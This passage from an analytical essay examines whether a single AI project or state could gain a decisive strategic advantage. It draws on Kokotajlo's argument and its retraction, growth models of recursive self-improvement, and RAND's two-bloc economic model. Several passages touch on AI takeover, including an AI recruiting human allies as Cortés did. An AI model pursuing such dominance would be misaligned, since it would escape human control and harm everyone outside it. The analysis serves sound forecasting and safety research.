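| Economic growth after takeoff | Accelerates, with no significant slower doublings first | Accelerates, after doublings of about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Takes years or longer to double |
| Distributed AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

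Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Christiano expects AI to be distributed. Hanson also expects distributed AI, but without an explosion. In these four cases, AI is expected to be distributed unless there is a discontinuity. Daniel Kokotajlo's view doesn't fit any of the columns, because he thinks one project could get a decisive lead without a discontinuity.

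### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He began with war, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the world of 1910. Warships changed so quickly that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, thirty years of it will take between three years and 0.3 years, so a lead of that length should be enough to dominate.

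Kokotajlo then used a toy model to explain how a project could get such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can use every public innovation plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 100 secret ones, and nine rivals have 60 each. The rivals have 540 secrets between them, but they don't share, so each can use only 1,060 innovations while the leader can use 1,100. The leader therefore makes new discoveries slightly faster than any one rival, and its margin grows.

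For this to work, the leader must prevent most leaks and pay for its research without selling its innovations. Kokotajlo thought both were possible for a few years. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. Google's parent company was covering losses of about a billion dollars a year at DeepMind, which had never made a profit.

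In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The front-runner has a one-year lead, which spies, leaks and sales reduce to six months. Kokotajlo says those six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress 30 to 300 times faster than it was then. At the speeds he started with, 10 to 100 times faster, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thinks are necessary.

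Readers also questioned the thirty-year figure. One doubted that the German army of 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because European industry at that time could not have supplied enough fuel and steel for the army's tanks. Another objected that Kokotajlo had based the figure on large countries, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year would have only about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy.

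Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed with an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth and ruled the country three years later. In an earlier discussion of Grace's summary, some readers pointed out that Cortés had help from European diseases and many local allies, and Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. The conquest shows that a small force can take over a large society, but it is poor evidence that technology alone was responsible, or that a thirty-year technological lead would be enough.

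### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a follower gains 10 new ideas a year and the leader has 30 that the follower lacks. The follower needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 100 ideas a year and can close the same 30-idea gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas that the follower lacks.

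If both projects kept all their ideas secret and developed in the same way, the lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas are its own and the rest are public, the public ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

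The table continues the example for the first year after research speeds up. Both projects gain 100 public ideas, and the leader also makes some secret discoveries. The follower makes none of its own and steals nothing.

| Leader's new secret ideas | Share of all new ideas | Secret ideas after a year | Lead in time after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 9% | 40 | 4.8 months |
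| 50 | 33% | 80 | 9.6 months |
| 100 | 50% | 130 | 15.6 months |
| 270 | 73% | 300 | 3 years |

With 10 new secrets, the leader has more secret ideas than ever, but its lead has fallen from three years to under five months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

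### What survives the retraction

Measured in years, the lead a project needs may shrink along with the lead it has. In the example, the 300 ideas a leader needs take thirty years at the old speed and three years at the new one. A leader with 30 secret ideas has a tenth of what it needs at either speed. If power depends on the number of ideas, faster progress alone doesn't change how close the leader is to a decisive advantage. A reader suggested that power does depend on ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo replied that this might be right and that his own model was "a bit janky".

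A leader can still reach 300 secrets if it makes a large share of the world's progress. Kokotajlo's review suggests that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. In the table, a leader with a third of the new ideas adds 50 secrets a year, so it would need more than five years to get from 30 to 300. Thirty per cent therefore seems too low for a short takeoff, unless the leader's secrets also speed up its research or it can dominate with much less than thirty years of extra progress.

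Other advantages could help the front-runner keep its lead. A company known to be ahead can attract staff and investors more easily, get more data from its users, and lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Kokotajlo had expected these advantages to maintain the lead, but he now thinks they would have to be very strong to offset the effect of faster public progress.

The example treats all ideas as equal, but a leader may not need an advantage in everything. One reader of the review distinguished a "broad" decisive advantage, across many abilities, from a "tall" one, in a single very important ability. Progress in a new field is often quick at first, while there are still easy discoveries to make, so a project that entered early might get far ahead in that field even if its overall lead stayed small. For the same reason, different projects could gain an advantage in different fields,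 and then it's possible that none of them could dominate.

### Whether leaks and budgets would keep pace

Kokotajlo's argument also depends on secrets lasting. He expects research to speed up much more than spying, because spies would still have to work their way into organisations run by people. Suppose a project makes 10 secret discoveries a year and loses 5 of them to spies. If research speeds up tenfold and spying doesn't, the project makes 100 discoveries and still loses 5, so the share it keeps rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If spying also speeds up tenfold, it loses 50 and the share doesn't change. Kokotajlo notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but he thinks an AI company could do better because it is much smaller than an economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

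Readers disagreed about how useful stolen secrets would be. One thought a rival with only a few months might not learn to use stolen code as skilfully as the people who wrote it. Another expected AI to speed up this learning too, since the rival could automate much of the testing.

Counting thefts can also be misleading, because a stolen model contains the results of every discovery used to build it. If research becomes ten times as fast, one theft a year can transfer ten times as many ideas, so losses grow even if thefts become no more frequent. The losses from departing employees are less likely to grow as much, because people don't change jobs ten times as often. Kokotajlo's assumption is therefore more plausible for know-how than for finished models.

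A stolen idea is also of little use to an actor that can't implement it. One reader compared AI with battleships. When a new design made the old fleets obsolete, every country with suitable shipyards could build the new ships, and the arms race started over. In AI, chips would be the equivalent of the shipyards.

Rapid growth would also strengthen Christiano's objection that a leader which refuses to sell its technology has less money than rivals that trade. If its rivals' budgets doubled every year and its own stayed the same, its budget relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its starting level in three years. A reader suggested that a company could earn revenue and still keep its technology secret by selling only the use of its AI, as Google does with its search engine, and Kokotajlo accepted the point.

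### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Leading companies now operate much as that reader suggested, selling access to closed models while keeping the parameters and many of the methods secret, although distillation lets competitors copy some of the models' capabilities. Working in complete secrecy has become far more expensive than it was for DeepMind. Five years of compute and infrastructure at Anthropic's recent rate of spending would cost about $200 billion, and the company would have to persuade investors to pay for it without any sales.

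Progress seems to have accelerated, though nowhere near tenfold so far. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models had stayed the same number of points behind, their lag would have fallen from three months to about two. Instead, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose to four months. Unlike in Kokotajlo's corrected example, the lead in time did not shrink, which is what one would expect if followers took a fairly constant time to copy each advance.

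This is weak evidence because the acceleration was small, the estimates are uncertain and cover only released models, and the lag on hacking tasks seems to have shrunk over the same period.

There is now evidence on several of MTAIR's factors. The cost of frontier training and the leaders' huge chip purchases favour concentration, while published methods, open-weight models and fast imitation favour distribution. There is little sign so far of leaders eliminating trailing competitors, and Anthropic rents a data centre from its competitor SpaceXAI. That could change if one of these companies thought a decisive advantage was near.

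Kokotajlo's revised argument depends most on the share of the world's progress that one project makes and keeps secret, which is still unknown. We can't infer it from scores on a public index. When OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in June 2026, both may have been relying mostly on widely known ideas, or each may have made many discoveries that the other lacked. An outside evaluator could learn more by asking how much worse a company's newest model would be if its researchers had used only published methods.

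## What do growth models say about when a lead becomes decisive?

Growth models of AI describe a loop in which AI systems do research that improves AI software, and the better software lets the same chips do more research. A lead of a few months becomes more valuable over time if each turn of the loop is quicker than the last, but gradually stops mattering if each turn is slower.

### The returns parameter

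Let *E* be the total research effort that people and machines have put into AI software so far. Let *A* be the software's efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to get the same result. The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times *A* doubles when *E* doubles. With suitable units,

*A* = *E*ʳ

Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to *A*, and therefore to *E*ʳ.

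If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the AI workforce. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort quadruples the workforce, so the next doubling takes half as long. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| *r* | Growth in the AI workforce per doubling of total effort | Months for each successive doubling |
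|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

With *r* above 1, progress accelerates even without more chips. In the last row, an infinite number of doublings would fit into two years. Real software can't improve without limit, so the acceleration must eventually stop. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treat the distance to that limit as a separate input. They also account for the initial speed-up from automating research and the waste when many researchers work in parallel.

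### How large is *r*?

In most industries, new ideas get harder to find. Farming and semiconductors, for example, have needed more and more research to keep progress steady. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that the loop could overcome these diminishing returns, meaning that *r* could be above 1.

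*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues published in September 2026, gives a quick way to estimate *r*. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The rates are logarithmic, so a ninefold rise in a year is twice as fast as a threefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1.

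Both figures are uncertain. The table applies their formula to the other estimates of software progress they collected. It includes a column for effort that only doubles each year, because the leading developers' staff has grown two- to threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* if effort triples | *r* if effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | first stage of training, small models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
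| 2.5-fold | first stage of training, frontier models | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | first stage of training | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | all stages | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | all stages | 2.1 | 3.3 |

These values range from well below 1 to well above it, so the historical record doesn't settle whether a fully automated loop would accelerate. *r* could also start above 1 and fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries.

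### What growth does to a lead in time

If capability doubles every four months, a project four months ahead is always twice as capable as its follower. If growth accelerates, the same lead in time gives a larger ratio at later dates. Suppose capability grows as one over the number of months left before some limit date. A year before that date, the front-runner's capability is 1/12 and that of a follower three months behind is 1/15, so the front-runner is 1.25 times as capable. The table shows the front-runner's advantage from the same three-month lead at later dates. Its last column uses the loop with *r* = 2, in which software efficiency grows as one over the square of the time left.

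| Time before the limit date | Steady doubling every four months | One over the time left | Loop with *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.7 times | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 1.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 week | 1.7 times | 14 times | 196 times |

The follower makes no mistakes in this example and stays exactly three months behind, like the second car in Kokotajlo's comparison. But the front-runner's large advantage is brief, because the follower reaches the same software limit three months after the front-runner does. The front-runner would have to use its advantage in that time, which may be too short to build many weapons or factories.

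When *r* is below 1, the advantage from a fixed time lead shrinks. If *r* is 0.5, software efficiency grows by the same amount each year. A three-month lead then makes the front-runner's software 1.33 times as efficient as its rival's after one year, but only 1.05 times after five.

A project with fewer chips could also fall far behind during an explosion driven entirely by software. Suppose two projects start the loop on the same day with the same software, but one has half as many chips and so half as many AI researchers. Each step takes the smaller project twice as long. With *r* = 2, the larger project reaches its limit date after two years and the smaller one after four, unless it can copy the larger one.

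### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Tom Davidson put the loop into a model of the whole economy in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His measure of progress is the "effective compute" in the world's largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson modelled how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The model then simulated growth in software, chips and spending, with AI taking over more of the research as it improved.

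| Version of the model | Time from a fifth to all cognitive work |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Detailed model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Detailed model, with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

A tenth of the varied runs took 0.8 years or less, and another tenth took 12.5 years or more. Davidson also expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, because the AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

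The Open Philanthropy model shows how automation could change the value of a lead, though it has only one frontier and so can't show who would be ahead. If the 10,000-fold rise in effective compute takes twelve years, effective compute roughly doubles each year, so a developer with a one-year lead has about twice as much as its rival. If AI's help shortens the rise to five years, the same lead gives it about six times as much.

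Some of the inputs to Davidson's model are now out of date. He thought software efficiency was doubling about once a year, but most of the newer estimates above are faster. His model also left out delays in putting AI to use and any limits imposed by data.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leading project could become dominant without fighting anyone if its economy outgrew everyone else's. A simple test of this compares how long the project would need to produce half of the world's output with how long its lead is likely to last. The test assumes that the project doesn't seize anything or manipulate anyone.

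A project that starts with 0.1 per cent of world output, or about $100 billion a year, would need about ten doublings to match the rest of the world if everyone else's output stayed constant. The rest of the world starts with 999 times as much output, and ten doublings multiply the project's output by 1,024. At three months per doubling, ten doublings would take two and a half years.

Followers have recently taken about six months to match the leaders' released models. In six months the project would double twice and reach 0.4 per cent of world output. It would have to double every 18 days to reach half of world output in that time. An actor that starts larger would need far less time to reach half.

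| Starting share of world output | Doublings needed | Time at three months each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 30 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 20 months |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 months |
| 25% | 1.6 | 5 months |

A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, could therefore pass the test with a six-month lead that would be too short for a company. This supports Christiano and Kokotajlo's shared view that states are more plausible contenders than firms.

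Even the country would need extraordinary growth. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, or doubled about every seven and a half months. At that rate, ten doublings would take more than six years. If the rest of the world doubled its output every year, the small project would need about three years and four months instead of two and a half years. If the rest of the world also began doubling every three months, only half a year after the project did, the project would stay at four times its original relative size and never catch up.

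A project that could win a war or capture a government would not need to pass this test.

### RAND's model of two blocs

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, examines how an early lead could grow through ordinary economic feedback. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. An actor may have this advantage without having a decisive strategic advantage, because it concerns income and not the power to coerce.

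His model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more computing equipment it has. While chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations decide what happens once the leader's initial advantages have faded:

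yearly change in technology gap = −*q* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap

*q* and *d* are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own, for example through imitation. *β* measures how much a developer learns from wider use of its AI, and *ρ* measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. (Sytsma uses different symbols for *q* and *d* and writes them as negative numbers.) The gaps shrink if *q* × *d* is greater than *β* × *ρ* and widen if it is smaller.

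In one of Sytsma's examples, *q* and *d* are both 0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The follower catches up because *qd* (0.0625) is greater than *βρ* (0.005). In another, *q* and *d* are both 0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. Each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other didn't exist, but both keep growing because *qd* (0.04) is far smaller than *βρ* (0.81). A leader could therefore pull away even if its technology leaked to the follower and its AI didn't speed up AI research.

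Scarce chips change the condition, because a bloc can't deploy AI that it has no hardware to run. The leader can still use its higher income to buy more hardware. If *μ* measures how strongly income feeds into hardware, and *k* is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself, the lead grows when *β* × *μ* is greater than *q* × (*k* − *μ*). In the example with strong learning, the lead still grows, since 0.09 is greater than 0.02. But in an example with weaker learning, which Sytsma calls a "stable gap", the lead grows when chips are plentiful and shrinks when they are scarce. A chip shortage can restrain a leader or protect it, depending on how much of its extra income it turns into hardware.

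### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted between three months and two years. The table shows how often the leader reached at least 100 times the follower's income within twenty years.

| Length of initial advantage | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
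|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The lead shrank in about a fifth of runs, regardless of how long the initial advantage lasted. It grew without reaching 100-fold in just over a quarter, and in those runs the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after twenty years. So a lead that grows indefinitely in the model may still be far too small for domination within a human lifetime.

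In 96 per cent of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, better AI sped up AI research enough for the technology gap to widen by itself. Reinvestment in hardware explained 80 of the other runs, and learning from wider use explained two. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about ten years for the runs with self-reinforcing research and 14.5 years for the others. Some of the self-reinforcing runs took only three years.

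The headline figure of about half reflects the chosen ranges more than it reflects the world. Sytsma let *q* vary evenly from 0.3, where the technology gap closes quickly, to −0.5, where it reinforces itself. About five-eighths of the runs therefore began with a self-reinforcing technology gap. Nearly four in five of those ended with a 100-fold income gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. Sytsma says that the results are not forecasts and that some of the ranges are speculative.

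He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong policy of denying the leader chips and slowing its research prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Restricting where the leader could sell and deploy its AI was much less effective. Acting earlier generally helped, but a government would have to act before it knew for sure which kind of growth it was facing.

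Sytsma stresses that the model measures income and leaves out military power, alliances and every country outside the two blocs. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have nuclear weapons. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under its owners' control. The equations use income per person, so a country with 100 times the income per person of a neighbour 100 times as populous would only match that neighbour's total output.

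### Is the loop already running?

AI doesn't yet do all the research at any company, so the value of *r* alone can't show whether the loop sustains itself today. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much more research a developer gets done when its AI improves. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must double the developer's research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, which is about 15 per cent more research per point.

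Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison using a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude, the company's AI, made them about four times as productive. The best Claude model in their calculation was 16 points above the one available in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. The researchers think even 9 per cent is probably too high. A survey of technical workers by the evaluation organisation METR found gains of 1.4- to twofold, and a twofold gain over the same range would be only about 4 per cent per point.

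But their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on *r*. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year while effort tripled, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The loop would then be self-sustaining on Anthropic's figure but not on METR's. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase, since the latest models seem to help researchers much more per point than earlier ones did.

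Anthropic has published other measures of its own automation. The amount of code each engineer added to its systems per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, a preview of its Mythos model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models.

These are the company's own figures, and both cover only part of the work. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a research project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project takes 65 per cent as long as before, a speedup of about 1.5-fold. Some of the extra code may also be unnecessary. Choosing well between two experiments is closer to real research, but it doesn't show that the AI could have thought of the experiments or run the project.

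OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI that writes code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that the company finds such AI useful, but it measures what OpenAI puts into research, not the results. If gains in software efficiency haven't sped up in proportion, the increase would even suggest a lower *r*.

In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark put the chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. His estimate could be consistent with the earlier two, since an AI that builds its successor unaided may do so no faster than people did. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction.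 It places the start of self-amplifying progress at the point where AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, however intelligent the AI is.

### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

A self-reinforcing loop can still slow down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that computing power, energy, data and human decisions could all limit it. Shortages of computing power have received the most attention.

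Eth and Davidson consider two such obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think developers could work around both. They note in an online summary of their paper that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If an experiment needs half as much computing next year, the same chips can run twice as many.

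This reply is weaker if researchers must test their ideas at the size of the largest models. The estimates above suggest a related problem, since software efficiency rose much faster for frontier models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but efficiency above the level of compute adds nothing. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the developer gets more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have favoured methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have found other methods.

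Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps each take half the computing in a training run, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The whole run still needs just over half as much computing as before. The company's training efficiency would roughly double in a short burst, then stall until someone improved the other step.

No one yet knows how much adding AI researchers could make up for a lack of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how developers responded to changing prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests testing it directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though a company could make it cheaper by using AI in place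 of the human researchers.

A compute bottleneck would weaken the case for a runaway leader, because a follower with as many chips as the leader could keep pace. A follower with a tenth as many would still fall further behind. The leader could also overcome the bottleneck by selling its AI and using the revenue to buy more hardware, but this is slower than a pure software loop and would give rivals longer to respond.

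### Where are the other competitors?

None of these models has more than two competitors.

| Model | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Returns parameter *r* | one body of research |
| Davidson's model of 2023 | the world's largest training run |
| Economic takeover test | one project and the rest of the world |
| Sytsma | two blocs |
| Cunningham and colleagues | one loop, for either a single firm or a whole economy |

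*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lists how several research actors interact among the questions that earlier work left open. The simple loop with *r* = 2 gives some idea of why this matters. If one project had all the world's AI chips, it would reach its limit date in two years. If ten equal projects shared the chips and kept every discovery secret, each would have a tenth of the AI researchers and take twenty years. If the ten published every discovery immediately, they would all get there in two years, but none would have a lead.

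Real developers fall between these extremes. How quickly a front-runner pulls away depends on how much of its progress the others can copy, and Sytsma had to guess that fraction.

He set the upper end of his range for self-reinforcing research by starting with software that doubles every six months and assuming that automation would make progress four times as fast. He also assumed that only half of software progress affects the broad quality of a bloc's AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation and leaks. The technology gap then grows at a rate of about 0.5 a year. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the rate would be about 0.1. More rivals would probably lower the leader's share, since each could imitate the leader, but adding more would make little difference if they all lacked the chips to use what they copied.
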